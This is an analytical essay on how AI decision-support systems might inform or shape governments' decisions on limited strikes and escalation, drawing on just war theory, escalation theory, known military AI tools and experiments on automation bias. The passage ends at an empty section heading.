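# AI Recommendations in Limited Uses of Force and in Decisions to Escalate

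## Limited force, large-scale war and the claim about AI

Before a government uses armed force, its officials have to judge what an adversary is doing, what an attack would achieve and how the adversary would respond. Artificial intelligence (AI) already contributes to these judgements indirectly, because intelligence agencies use it to collect and analyse information. Scholars of the resort to force, meaning a state's decision whether and when to use armed force rather than how to fight, disagree about how much more AI will contribute. Some expect it to contribute directly to decisions to start wars. Others think it is more likely to influence smaller decisions, such as whether to fire a missile at one building or send commandos across a border for a night. Most of the software they have in mind is decision support, which gives people analysis, predictions or recommendations and leaves the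 decision to them.

Neil Renic, who lectures in military ethics at the University of New South Wales, warns in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (2026) that AI will wear away the moral and political judgement that decisions on force require. The first half of the article applies this warning to large-scale war. Renic then imagines a critic who objects that he is asking too much of AI. The critic argues that AI systems, however sophisticated, are unlikely ever to be "the primary determinant" of whether a state begins organised hostilities at scale, and that algorithmic recommendations and predictions will more likely inform discrete, time-limited violence. Renic cites no evidence for this prediction and does not try to refute it. He argues instead that limited force has dangers of its own.

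One of those dangers is that a small strike grows into a large war. Another is action bias, the tendency to act even when the reasons do not favour acting over waiting. Renic gives the example of a goalkeeper who dives at a penalty instead of standing still. His military example is Lavender, an Israeli system for generating targets, whose users reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. The parallel is imperfect, as he concedes, because those officers were choosing targets in a war that had already begun. He also allows that software without panic, rage or hatred might help to calm a crisis.

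The prediction is somewhat plausible. Whether to strike one site tonight is a fairly narrow question, of a kind that analysts have met before. Whether to go to war also raises the question of what would count as winning. The answer differs from war to war, which is part of the basis for Renic's doubts about prediction. Leaders also have strong political reasons to be seen making the decision to go to war themselves. None of this shows how much AI might influence a decision that leaders still make.

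### What counts as limited force

Limited force is a strike, raid or similar act, short of war, that a state intends to be small, brief and complete in itself. Renic's examples are a temporary no-fly zone (a ban on an adversary's flights over an area, enforced by aircraft), a strike on a leader by missile, drone or crewed aircraft, and a raid by special forces. Large-scale war is sustained fighting between organised forces, with no end fixed in advance. Brunstetter and Braun, in *From Jus ad Bellum to Jus ad Vim* (2013), quote the philosopher Brian Orend, who holds that war requires a conscious commitment and significant mobilisation, so a clash between two border patrols does not count. They also cite the Council on Foreign Relations, a US research institute, which counted thirty-six "discrete military operations" by the United States, each with a defined goal that did not include conquering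 an army or holding territory.

The definition depends on what a state intends, and operations do not always go as intended. NATO's operation over Libya in 2011 started as a no-fly zone to protect civilians and ended as a campaign for regime change. The no-fly zones over Iraq stayed limited in the sense that they did not themselves become an invasion, but the patrols went on for years and people died during them.

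### Jus ad vim and its critics

Just war theory, the tradition of moral thought about when and how states may fight, has principles for starting a war, called jus ad bellum. Michael Walzer, perhaps the tradition's best-known living author, argued in the preface to the 2006 edition of *Just and Unjust Wars* that these principles fit small uses of force badly. International law may count a pinpoint missile strike as an act of war, he wrote, but it is common sense that such a strike differs from an invasion, whose consequences are unpredictable and often catastrophic. He proposed a separate ethics for measures short of war, called jus ad vim, or the just use of force. It was meant to "maneuver between our conception of combat and our conception of police work", in words quoted by the magazine Providence (2021).

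Walzer did little more than name the ethics of limited force, and Brunstetter and Braun supplied its principles. Under their scheme, a state has more causes for limited force than for war. A terrorist bombing, an attack on an embassy or the kidnapping of its citizens may justify some force without justifying an invasion. In return, the state must accept tighter restraints than it would in war. It must try diplomacy and policing first, limit its aims to what small force can achieve, and protect civilians more strictly than the rules of war demand, because a lesser provocation leaves less excuse for killing bystanders.

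They added the probability of escalation to these familiar criteria. Limited force is permitted more widely than war because it is meant to avoid war. An operation with a high probability of ending in war loses that wider permission and has to satisfy the stricter jus ad bellum. The estimated chance of war is therefore unusually important, because it determines which body of rules applies. This helps explain why Renic picks out this principle and the older requirement of a reasonable prospect of success as the two parts of just war thinking that look most suited to a machine that works with probabilities.

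Brunstetter and Braun admit that their criterion is ambiguous in practice. They judge that US drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen carried little risk of war with either state, but could still feed a cycle of reprisals and help terrorists to recruit. They also suggest that if a strike had a good chance of stopping a state from acquiring nuclear weapons or losing control of a chemical arsenal, perhaps it should go ahead even though its failure would mean war. This exception would cover some of the cases where the criterion is most needed.

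Brunstetter developed the theory at length in *Just and Unjust Uses of Limited Force* (2021). Two maxims govern it, a "presumption against escalation" and a "predisposition towards maximal restraint". In his review essay *But Is It Good Enough?* (2022), Christian Braun (not Brunstetter's co-author of the same surname) describes the accompanying practical test, which Brunstetter calls the Rubicon assessment. Once a government has established that force is justifiable, it asks whether the case warrants a conventional war or only something smaller. If it chooses the smaller option, it may hope for a "truncated" victory, such as containing a threat or restoring a modest degree of order. Brunstetter sees a limited strike as an alternative to war, so he thinks a state should not try a strike first and keep war in reserve. He therefore rejects Walzer's claim that force short of war obviously comes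 before war.

Helen Frowe, a philosopher who works on the ethics of killing in war, thinks jus ad vim is unnecessary. In *On the Redundancy of Jus ad Vim* (2016), she argued that the traditional principles are sufficient if properly understood. The clearest example is proportionality, which requires a state to weigh all the relevant harms of using force, including those of escalation, against the goods, so a further principle about escalation adds nothing. Brunstetter replied in *Jus ad Vim* (2016) that the disagreement came from rival schools. He said Frowe argues as a revisionist, who judges violence in war by individual rights and liability, whereas he starts from international practice, in which a grey area has opened between law enforcement and war. In a response printed beneath his, Frowe answered that none of her criticisms depends on revisionism and that a gap in the law does not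 prove a gap in morality.

Frowe seems to have the stronger argument on the narrow point about escalation, but the two positions still differ. If escalation is one harm among others, a strike with a one-in-five chance of starting a war might still be right, given a large enough benefit. Brunstetter's presumption would rule out the same strike in nearly every case. In *Reviewing Just and Unjust Uses of Limited Force* (The Strategy Bridge, 2022), Paul Vicars objects that this makes escalation even to a just war immoral, except in a humanitarian catastrophe, and he finds too little argument for a starting point on which so much depends. The dispute matters less for the use of AI than its intensity suggests, because both sides need somebody to estimate the chance of escalation.

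A more practical objection is that the theory makes violence easier to start. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady, whom Brunstetter and Braun answer in their article, held that political violence on any scale should meet a test of genuine reluctance and that nobody needs a more permissive theory. The historian Samuel Moyn went further in *Humane* (2022), though without mentioning jus ad vim. He wrote that force that looks humane is "especially apt to endure in time and spread in space". President Obama required near-certainty that a strike would harm no civilians, and Moyn thought this rule served to cover an expansion of the US military footprint.

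Frequency matters even to someone who accepts the presumption against escalation. Suppose, for illustration only, that each operation has an independent 2 per cent chance of leading to war. Any one operation might well pass the test, but over thirty-six operations, the number the Council on Foreign Relations counted, the chance of at least one war is slightly more than half.

Brunstetter replies to the complaint that he wrote the theory partly against the abuses of the Obama years and built the two maxims to prevent a repetition. Christian Braun would keep limited force but combine it with mediation, demobilisation and reconciliation, so that states need it less often. Both describe what governments ought to do with a permission, while the critics worry about what governments will do with it. The drone programme supports the critics. As Brunstetter and Braun themselves report, it began by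 targeting only high-level leaders and widened to people whose pattern of behaviour looked suspicious. Renic sympathises with the complaint but keeps the presumption against escalation. This is reasonable, because one can doubt that limited force needs its own permissive theory and still want states to presume against escalating it.

### Ladders, thresholds and accidents

Brunstetter treats escalation as crossing a single line between limited force and war. Strategists use the word more broadly. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), published by the US research organisation RAND, gives a standard definition of escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. On that definition, a strike can escalate a conflict a good deal without starting a war, even if the side that launched it thinks nothing important has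 changed. A conflict can also escalate by spreading to new places or domains while the fighting in the original place stays the same.

The best-known picture of the process is the escalation ladder of Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist. In *On Escalation* (1965), Kahn arranged 44 rungs in seven groups with six thresholds between them. The lowest rung is an "ostensible crisis", which a review in The Harvard Crimson (1965) explained as one where neither side takes the other's demands seriously. Nuclear weapons come into use at about rung 21, and at rung 44, "spasm or insensate war", a country fires everything it has. Kahn's earlier writing had treated escalation as probably uncontrollable. According to Prospect, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 suggested that governments could manage a nuclear confrontation step by step, at least near the start, and the ladder expressed that idea.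 The New York Review of Books remarked that Kahn had built a ladder and not an elevator. A state at each rung has choices, including the choice to stop.

Kahn meant his escalation ladder as an aid to thinking and warned against treating it as a template for every crisis (Georgetown Security Studies Review, 2022). The standing criticism is that it assumes too much calm. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear policy, faulted the Cold War literature that Kahn exemplified for relying on rational choice, which might be scarce once somebody had used a nuclear weapon.

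An attacker does not alone determine whether a strike remains a self-contained episode or becomes a step in a wider escalation. In 2022 some Americans proposed a no-fly zone over Ukraine as a humanitarian measure without substantial risk. NATO leaders rejected the proposal because, according to The Strategy Bridge's *Reconstructing the Ladder*, its supporters had underestimated how hard it would be to control escalation in an operation that exposed aircraft and crews to enemy fire. The proposal was for limited force by any definition, but whether it stayed limited would have depended partly on Russia's response.

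*Dangerous Thresholds* classifies escalation by cause, which is more useful than the ladder for asking where software could make a difference. In deliberate escalation, a side raises the stakes on purpose to gain an advantage, avoid defeat or send a signal. The remedy is deterrence, which works best when the adversary expects the move both to fail and to bring punishment. In inadvertent escalation, a side acts on purpose but does not see that the enemy will regard the act as crossing a threshold. The remedy is for each side to learn the other's thresholds and make its own clear. Accidental escalation comes from mistakes, such as bombing the wrong building or flying over the wrong border, and commanders reduce it through training, discipline and clear rules of engagement. A decision-support system could affect all three kinds of escalation. A forecast of easy success may encourage a deliberate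 step, a poor model of the adversary may hide a threshold, and a data error may put the wrong building on a target list.

History gives some support to Renic's imagined critic. According to the MIT Center for International Studies, incidents can escalate a crisis, but truly inadvertent wars are rare, and few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. Kahn likewise thought that nuclear annihilation was unlikely to happen by accident and that nations might choose to escalate to it. If wars nearly always begin with a decision, machine errors alone are unlikely to cause many of them. That reasoning does not cover machines that alter what leaders believe when they decide, and the historical record offers little evidence about such machines because it comes almost entirely from before they existed.

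### The case that AI will reach decisions on war

Toni Erskine, a scholar of international politics at the Australian National University, and Steven Miller of Harvard edited the special issue in which Renic's article appeared. In their introduction, *Computer says, "war"* (2026), they expect a larger role for AI than Renic does, and hold that more direct contributions by existing AI systems to decisions on the resort to force are "imminent and inevitable".

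They describe two routes. The first is automated self-defence, in which a system detects an attack and responds with force without a human decision at that moment. A state that installs such a system has in effect decided in advance to let it choose whether to start a conflict in the circumstances it covers. Two underwater drones from rival navies might react to each other and start a fight that neither government wanted, or software might respond to a cyber attack in a way that the other side interprets as an act of war. The second route is decision support, in which software supplies predictions or recommendations and people make the final decision.

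They expect this mainly because states have reason to want machine-learning systems and companies are willing to supply them. Decisions on war depend on assessing threats and predicting what an adversary will do, tasks that machine learning is said to do well. Courts, hospitals and airlines already rely on such systems, and states fear falling behind their rivals. Technology companies that once kept their distance from military work now seek it. In late 2024, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all entered agreements that opened their models to US defence or national security work. Erskine and Miller also cite reports that the consultancy Rhombus Power and contractors working with US special forces tested systems for anticipating attacks, with the contractors using theirs against the Taliban.

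This makes a good case that governments will adopt the tools, but a weaker one that the tools will influence decisions to go to war. A system that warns of an enemy attack does something different from one that recommends starting a war, and a minister can ignore software that the ministry has bought. The word "inevitable" also fits poorly with another sentence in the same article, where Erskine and Miller call their proposal that AI will increasingly enter these decisions "speculative". They mean speculation informed by existing technology and by changes already visible in other fields. That is fair, but their forecast is then a judgement about where institutions are heading, like the one Renic gives his critic, and no public record of an actual decision to go to war yet settles it.

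### Inform, shape, determine

In Renic's two sentences, AI can either be the "primary determinant" of a decision or help to "inform" it. Erskine and Miller use nearly the same pair of terms when they write of systems that would "determine or inform" the resort to war. Many possible roles fall between these two, so a third term is useful.

An output informs a decision when it is one piece of evidence among others. Suppose a cabinet is considering a raid on a militia camp. A system estimates a one-in-ten chance of retaliation against the country's embassies, and the intelligence service and an ambassador give their own views. The estimate informs the decision even if ministers would have approved the raid without it. To establish that an output informed a decision, an investigator needs only papers, minutes or testimony showing that it was presented to the decision-makers along with the other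 material they used.

An AI recommendation shapes a decision when the choice would have been different without it. Suppose a cabinet was leaning towards sanctions until an AI system ranked a missile strike above them. The ministers then debated the strike and voted for it, though each of them could have voted no. The system's influence is hard to prove because no one can observe what the cabinet would have done without the ranking. A draft order that changed after the ranking arrived would be good evidence. So would a comparison of many similar decisions, some made with the system and some without, or an experiment that gave the recommendation to officials at random. A minister's assurance that the ranking made no difference is weaker evidence, since people are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done.

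An AI output determines a decision only if it fixes the outcome and leaves no effective human choice. A clear example is an automated battery that fires back at a launch site before anyone can intervene. Another may be an officer who must approve a strike within seconds and cannot check the recommendation, even though a person presses the button. The evidence would come from system logs and procedures, which could show how long approval took, what information the officer could see, whether the officer could refuse and whether anybody ever did. A refusal rate near zero would not be enough by itself to show that nobody was really choosing, because it could also mean that the recommendations were good or that they matched what commanders already wanted.

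Most of the disagreement goes away once the middle term is in place. For example, a president might order a bombing campaign after weeks of briefings in which AI systems sorted the intercepts, estimated the adversary's intentions and ranked the options. Without the ranking, she would have chosen a blockade. She made the decision, so AI was not its primary determinant in any sense that excludes her, and the prediction in Renic's article holds. AI also contributed directly to a decision for war, so Erskine and Miller were right as well. Secrecy would make such a case hard for outsiders to recognise, because the public record would show only a president, a cabinet meeting and a signature.

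The two forecasts conflict in extreme cases. If an automated defence started a large-scale war, that would be clear evidence against the prediction. So would a leader whose role had shrunk to "merely endorsing computer-generated outputs". Erskine and Miller raise this danger for decisions on nuclear weapons, where time may be short and the system opaque.

AI can also influence a decision to go to war indirectly, through a smaller decision. Suppose an AI recommendation shapes only a single strike, the adversary treats the strike as an act of war, and the president then orders a full campaign on the advice of her generals, without using AI. AI had no part in the decision to go to war, as the critic in Renic's article expects, but the president would not have faced that decision without the earlier recommendation.

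## How a recommendation reaches decision-makers and how much weight they give it

By the time ministers discuss a limited strike, intelligence analysts, military planners and lawyers have already worked on it, and software can contribute to each group's work. In an early account of how it might, *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (2018), the international lawyers Deeks, Lubell and Murray thought it inevitable that governments would use machine learning to help decide whether, when and how to use force. They expected algorithms to estimate the likelihood of an attack, help identify the attacker, compare possible responses, predict how much force would be proportionate and recommend targets. They also suspected that algorithms already informed such decisions, several steps away from national leaders, because leaders rely on intelligence analysis and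 intelligence agencies increasingly rely on machine learning.

Publicly known use of AI in these decisions is still limited. Assaad and Williams (2026) write in *Technology and tactics* that, to their knowledge, AI-enabled decision-support systems contribute to decisions on the resort to force only indirectly, by helping to collect and analyse intelligence. Most of what follows therefore discusses existing tools together with uses that people have only proposed.

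Suppose a drone kills three soldiers at a base abroad. Their government suspects a militia across the border, which gets its weapons from a neighbouring state. The government is considering a single missile strike on the militia's depot. It wants to prevent further drone attacks and avoid a war with the state that arms the militia.

### From the first warning to the cabinet table

Warning software starts running before the drone is launched. It uses satellite images, intercepted calls, social media posts and records of earlier attacks to produce a risk score for each base. An analyst sees the scores, but the base commander hears only about those that cross a threshold. Whoever set the threshold has therefore decided in advance which risks the commander will not hear about, including moderate risks just below it.

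There is good public evidence that armed forces have used software in this way. In October 2019 a small team of US intelligence officers in Afghanistan, short of resources as NATO reduced its forces, began to build a tool called Raven Sentry to predict Taliban attacks on district and provincial centres. According to The Decoder's *AI warning system Raven Sentry*, the team had noticed that some attacks matched those of the 1980s in location, time of year and weapons. With help from Silicon Valley experts, they trained a neural network on three databases of past attacks and connected it to news reports, social media and 17 commercial sources of geographical data. Attacks were more likely when the temperature was above 4°C, the moon was below 30 per cent brightness and it was not raining. A political gathering or movement along an old infiltration route also raised the risk. Several of these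 signs usually had to occur together to trigger a warning.

By October 2020 the tool was about 70 per cent accurate. Colonel Thomas Spahr, who led the experiment, said it was about as accurate as human analysts but much faster. The figure does not separate false alarms from missed attacks, a difference that would matter a good deal to a commander. The analysts seem to have used the tool sensibly. They used its warnings to decide where to point spy satellites and which communications to intercept, rather than treating them as fact. Spahr also reported that the developers had to take shifts in the operations centre, and that trust in them led to trust in the output. It is natural for trust to grow this way, but working alongside the developers does not test the software.

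The other well-known example is the contractor Rhombus Power's prediction of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, made four months ahead with 80 per cent certainty, according to The Star's *US intelligence agencies’ embrace of generative AI* (2024). Its software draws on more than 5,000 streams of public data in 250 languages. In The National's *Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion?* (2023), its founder, Anshu Roy, described an analysis of Russia's intentions in late 2021 that was detailed enough to include local business transactions. One successful forecast is weak evidence of a reliable method. To judge the method, an outsider would need to see all the company's forecasts, including any of invasions that never happened. The two examples also may not be independent. In *The Economist*, a post about that magazine's coverage, Gradient Consulting credits Rhombus, its client, with building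 Raven Sentry.

Raven Sentry's task was easier than predicting an armed attack by a state, because the Taliban attacked often and repeated themselves, which gave the algorithm plenty to learn from. A militia that sends a drone every few weeks leaves a similar record. Deeks and colleagues point out that states have recognised relatively few incidents as armed attacks since 1945, that the circumstances vary enormously, and that a state may mass troops as a bluff. This supports the critic in Renic's article, who expects AI to contribute more to small operations than to decisions on war.

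After the attack, the government has to establish who sent the drone. Software could compare the wreckage, radar tracks, intercepted calls and claims of responsibility with those from earlier incidents. It might give a 75 per cent probability to the militia, 15 per cent to a rival group and 10 per cent to anyone else. Analysts would see these numbers and the evidence behind them, while ministers would probably hear that the militia did it. They might not hear that there is a 25 per cent chance someone else did, or that the numbers don't show whether the patron state ordered the attack.

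Attribution can also be manipulated. Writing mainly about cyber attacks, Deeks and colleagues describe how an aggressor could use fake communications, forged video and automated social media accounts to raise an algorithm's risk score for an innocent state. They also note that South Korea took several weeks to attribute the sinking of one of its warships to North Korea, longer than a government may feel able to wait after losing soldiers. The use of AI to help with attribution is only partly documented. The Star reported that by 2024 thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a generative AI tool built by the CIA. Osiris summarises openly available material, a much more limited task than identifying an attacker for a cabinet.

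Military planners then prepare options. They could give the software the available forces, the distances, the weather and the government's aims, and receive a ranked list: a missile strike on the depot, a raid on the drone workshop, more air defence at the base. The planners would see the whole list and the defence minister perhaps only the top three. A protest through the patron's ambassador might not be on the list at all, because the software was trained on military operations. Lauren Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that military decision-support systems can already help generate courses of action, although most are still in development. Such help with planning an operation falls well short of advising a cabinet on whether to launch one.

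The cabinet will also want to know how the militia and its patron would respond. Software could use their reactions to earlier strikes, their public statements and their deployments to estimate, for example, a 20 per cent chance of a serious reprisal within a month. The prime minister might see only that number, without the analysts' definition of "serious". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws, such as where a missile will land, from predictions about people, such as what an enemy will do. It says that no system can remove the uncertainty from predictions about people, and that traditional intelligence methods may be more useful because data on war are scarce. Using software to forecast an adversary's reply for a cabinet remains a proposal.

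The target list is the best-documented stage. Software combines images and sensor data with a database of known militia buildings, then proposes and ranks places to hit. Targeting officers and military lawyers see the details, while ministers approve only "the depot". Ministers may not be told how old the data is, and a four-day-old image will not show a family that moved into the guards' quarters yesterday. US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System, a platform that proposes and ranks targets, extensively in the war against Iran. Because that war was already under way, this is evidence that the tool exists, but not that it had any part in a decision to start fighting.

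Finally, the cabinet receives a short paper and a spoken briefing with three findings: the militia was responsible, the strike would destroy most of its drones, and a serious reprisal is unlikely. If each finding has an 80 per cent chance of being right and the three are independent, the chance that all three are right is only about 51 per cent. But a minister who hears "likely" three times may well conclude that the whole case is likely.

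In practice the findings would depend on one another. Deeks and colleagues warn of a cascade, in which a small bias in one algorithm's recommendation distorts the input to a second and then a third. Suppose the attribution software overstates the likelihood that the militia sent the drone, because the militia carried out the last ten attacks. The planners then ask only for militia targets, and the forecasters consider only how the militia would respond. If the rival group sent the drone, the cabinet will debate a strike that cannot stop the next attack, and no one there will have a reason to re-examine who was responsible.

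### How an output can steer a choice that people make

The ministers in this example could reject the strike at any point, but software can still shape their decision, most simply by leaving out an option. If the paper lists only three kinds of attack, a minister who would have preferred to wait two days and approach the patron state has to think of that option without help.

Defaults also give a recommendation weight. If planners have prepared the top-ranked strike for ten o'clock and will proceed unless the cabinet objects, a minister with doubts has to stop the strike rather than just withhold approval. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gives an example from air defence, where two accidents involving Patriot missiles killed three people in 2003. Errors in the automated tracking and identification of aircraft contributed, as did an established practice of relying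 on the automated settings.

A ranking can exaggerate small differences. If a strike scores 0.81 and a two-day delay scores 0.79, the gap may be meaningless, but the cabinet will probably discuss the strike first and for longer. The scores also depend on what the designers chose to count. A system that counts destroyed drones but ignores damage to diplomatic relations will tend to rank strikes first. Deeks and colleagues note that a state reluctant to use force would train its algorithms on different historical cases than a more willing state would. The analysis each government receives might then reflect the preferences it already had.

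An estimate can also mislead leaders if it comes without its uncertainty or evidence. Deeks and colleagues give the example of a system that reports only that "an anticipated attack is estimated at 90%", which leaders might act on without knowing where the figure came from. They suggest that the system should also list its evidence, such as images of troop movements, signs of stockpiling and the adversary's past behaviour in similar circumstances, so that leaders can see what is missing. In the depot case, the 20 per cent figure might be the central estimate in a range from 5 to 45 per cent. A minister could reasonably accept a 5 per cent risk of serious reprisals but refuse a 45 per cent risk.

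Speed also matters, because when software produces options in minutes, an official who wants another day to telephone the ambassador has to explain the delay. Renic therefore recommends that governments deliberately keep some slack in the process, and accept the inefficiency, so that people have room to weigh political, legal and moral considerations. Faster analysis could in principle give ministers more time to think, since they gain most of a day if it takes one hour instead of twenty-four. Whether they use that time to think or strike earlier depends more on the politics than on the software.

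Assaad and Williams, engineers at the Australian National University, explain why officials would struggle to notice such problems. They imagine a system with three groups of models. The first monitors sensor networks for departures from peacetime activity, such as missile launches. The second searches intelligence reports, media coverage and transcripts for anything unusual. Together they produce a threat analysis, which goes to both the decision-maker and the third group, which recommends strategies for using force.

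They see three sources of complexity in this system. The first is interactive and nonlinear complexity, which means that the parts depend on one another, so a fault in one can cause an error in another that has no obvious connection to it. The second is software complexity, which means that the models learn and work with probabilities, so users often cannot tell how the system reached a result. The third is dynamic complexity, which comes from speed and scale, because AI develops faster than safety rules and data arrive from many places with different delays. A recommendation might combine a radar track from a minute ago with a press report from last week, and so describe a situation that never existed at any one moment.

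In the most worrying example Assaad and Williams give, a model trained on an adversary's peacetime movements may fail when the adversary prepares to fight, which is when a government most needs it. The government could not fully test the system beforehand, because a realistic test would require an actual crisis. Nobody can therefore say how reliable the system will be in a crisis, which also makes it hard to train people to trust it to the right degree. Assaad and Williams recommend a safety review before any such system enters use, with the option of rejecting it, and say that experts must reassess it at set points.

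Some of these faults also occur in intelligence work without AI. Human analysts combine old and new reports, and errors spread from one agency to another. But a minister can ask an analyst to explain a judgment, and the answer is often useful even if it is incomplete. If an AI system cannot give a usable explanation, a non-specialist loses one of the few checks they have.

### What experiments have found about deference

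Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking. It can lead people to follow bad advice, or to miss a danger because the computer raised no alarm. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than the alternative. Researchers have studied both in medicine and aviation for years, but few experiments have used a military setting.

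Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest of the experiments described here, with about 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Sweden and South Korea. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which the aircraft were partly hidden and they had either ten or seven seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

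Among people who received AI advice, the chance of switching depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20 per cent for those with the least, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people with a little knowledge. People also switched more often when the task was harder. They followed a human slightly more often than an algorithm when the adviser had been extensively tested, but preferred the algorithm when the adviser was still in testing.

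These percentages measure how often people changed their answers, and some of those changes were from wrong to right. The advice must also have agreed with many first answers, so the proportion who switched when the adviser contradicted them was presumably higher. Many participants had good reason to want help, since on average they got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. The survey also dates from 2022, before chatbots were in everyday use, and the public's experience of AI has changed since.

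Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, and compared the results with those of 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the civilians in both sets of overall rates that the paper gives, which are 14 per cent against 23 per cent in its summary tables and 6.5 per cent against 11.6 per cent in its text. The cadets switched more often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 per cent of cases) than when it had not (4.6 per cent), but whether the adviser was human made no significant difference to them. Neither factor had a significant effect on the civilians.

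To separate bias from sensible use of advice, the researchers looked at the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves. They counted following wrong AI advice as automation bias and rejecting correct AI advice as algorithm aversion. The civilians followed wrong advice in 9 per cent of these trials. The researchers conclude that the cadets were less prone to these biases and suggest that military education and exposure to AI may be the reason, though they say they cannot prove it.

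The result has other possible explanations. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right, against 52 per cent for the civilians, so they had less need of advice. They were also all from one country's army, mostly men, and took part three years later. The result does weaken the simple prediction that soldiers will obey a machine because they are used to obeying orders. It is weaker evidence about what happens once a system has earned a good reputation. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If the depot software performs well in its first year, analysts may check it less carefully in the second.

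Surveys of attitudes also suggest caution. Kahn and colleagues report that Lushenko, writing alone and with Sparrow, found that some military respondents trusted AI in theory but had a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". Answers about trust are weaker evidence than behaviour, because an officer who believes in careful oversight may still approve the top recommendation without checking it when tired.

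### When people distrust the machine

Distrust of AI is common enough that we cannot assume decision-makers will follow its recommendations. In the nine-country survey, the people who knew least about AI followed its recommendations less often than those with a moderate background in it. Slightly more West Point cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, whereas in the civilian sample those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points. Cadets were also more worried than civilians about the dangers of AI, although more of them found it exciting.

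Ignoring a machine can be disastrous. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement. In 1983, by contrast, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a computer warning of American missiles to be false. A general instruction to trust the system would have helped the Vincennes crew but could have been catastrophic in Petrov's case, and the reverse is true of an instruction to distrust it. People need some way of telling when the system is right, and Assaad and Williams doubt that anyone can give them one for a decision to use force.

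Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, compared generative AI to a "crazy, drunk friend", capable of insight but inclined to make things up. He also said that analysts must be able to show exactly where information came from. If agencies follow that rule, an unexplained score for the militia's guilt should not reach the cabinet, but the rule is hard to keep when three soldiers are dead and the score is the only quick answer available.

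### Action bias and tired ministers

Renic's worry about action bias is partly about interfaces. He argues that screens and prompts change what users regard as possible and can accustom them to patterns of action. A system that keeps presenting targets encourages its user to approve them. He fears that opaque systems used under time pressure would "steer rather than sharpen the gaze" of their users. In the depot case, the software might offer a location, a weapon and a time, while an official would have to argue for waiting with nothing on the screen to support the argument.

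Decision support could also, arguably, reduce this danger. Leaders often make decisions in poor condition. The advisers who gathered in the White House Situation Room on 12 September 2001 were short of sleep, and ministers who have just lost soldiers may be angry as well as exhausted. Tired people overlook things and settle on the first plan that seems adequate. A US Army planning handbook from 2023 allows a commander who is extremely short of time to develop only one course of action. Software could examine many more in the same time, draw maps and diagrams of how each might develop, and simulate alternatives the group had overlooked. Wearable devices could warn officials that stress or lack of sleep was affecting them. People would still make the decision, but they would have more energy for the hard part.

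Software that reduces forty possible actions to three saves a tired minister a great deal of effort, but it can also remove the option to wait. Much depends on whether ministers can see what the software discarded and on what they asked it. If they ask only which target to hit, every answer will be a strike. Also asking what is likely to happen if they do nothing for 48 hours gives them a forecast for waiting, which makes that choice easier to defend.

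Neither side has tested its argument on decisions to use force. Renic's example of goalkeepers who dive too often involves no AI, so it shows that action bias exists but not that software makes it worse. The case for decision support consists largely of design proposals, without evidence that ministers who used such tools would decide better. Psychology also does not settle whether officials would lean toward action or inaction. Kahn and colleagues cite repeated findings that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action, which ought to make officials hesitate before striking. Deeks and colleagues expect the opposite pressure when an algorithm has recommended force, because an official who overruled it would be held responsible for the next attack. This seems right to me for the depot case, and the pressure would be stronger if the system kept a record of its advice.

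### From cadets to heads of government

The aircraft experiments differ greatly from a government's decision to use force. Each aircraft had a correct answer, and in the easier half of the rounds participants could see enough to find it. A decision to strike the depot has no known correct answer to check against, and even afterwards nobody can observe what would have happened without the strike. The participants worked alone, with seconds to decide and nothing at stake. A prime minister usually has hours or days, hears from advisers who disagree, and will have to defend the decision to parliament and the public. These conditions might reduce deference to a machine, because there is time to check its recommendation and somebody to object. They might also increase it, because a leader can deflect blame by citing a recommendation from an expensive and supposedly objective system.

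Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that identifying aircraft with a decision aid is work for fairly low-level military personnel, not "elites working in the White House". They think the public can often stand in for elites when there is no reason to expect their preferences to differ, but that assumption is unlikely to hold for a choice about war and peace. Neither of the aircraft studies measured whether AI advice changes a choice to use force. A more relevant experiment would put experienced officials through a simulated crisis, give them identical intelligence and randomly vary whether an AI system recommended a strike, recommended waiting or made no recommendation.

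The experiments are more informative about people lower down, whose work resembles the experimental task. The watch officer who classifies a radar track and the targeting officer who confirms that a building is a depot both make quick identifications with software. If they defer to it too readily, its errors will reach the head of government as findings from the intelligence service, with no label showing that they came from an algorithm. Linda Weissgold, a former CIA deputy director for analysis, told the Associated Press she doubted that some presidents would ever accept being told that "the black box just told me so". Analysts who expect that reaction will find other evidence and present the software's conclusion as their own judgement. This is how the process should work if they have really checked the conclusion, but if they have only looked for evidence that agreed with it, the president's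 distrust of black boxes will not protect against the software's errors.

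## Estimating whether a limited strike will escalate

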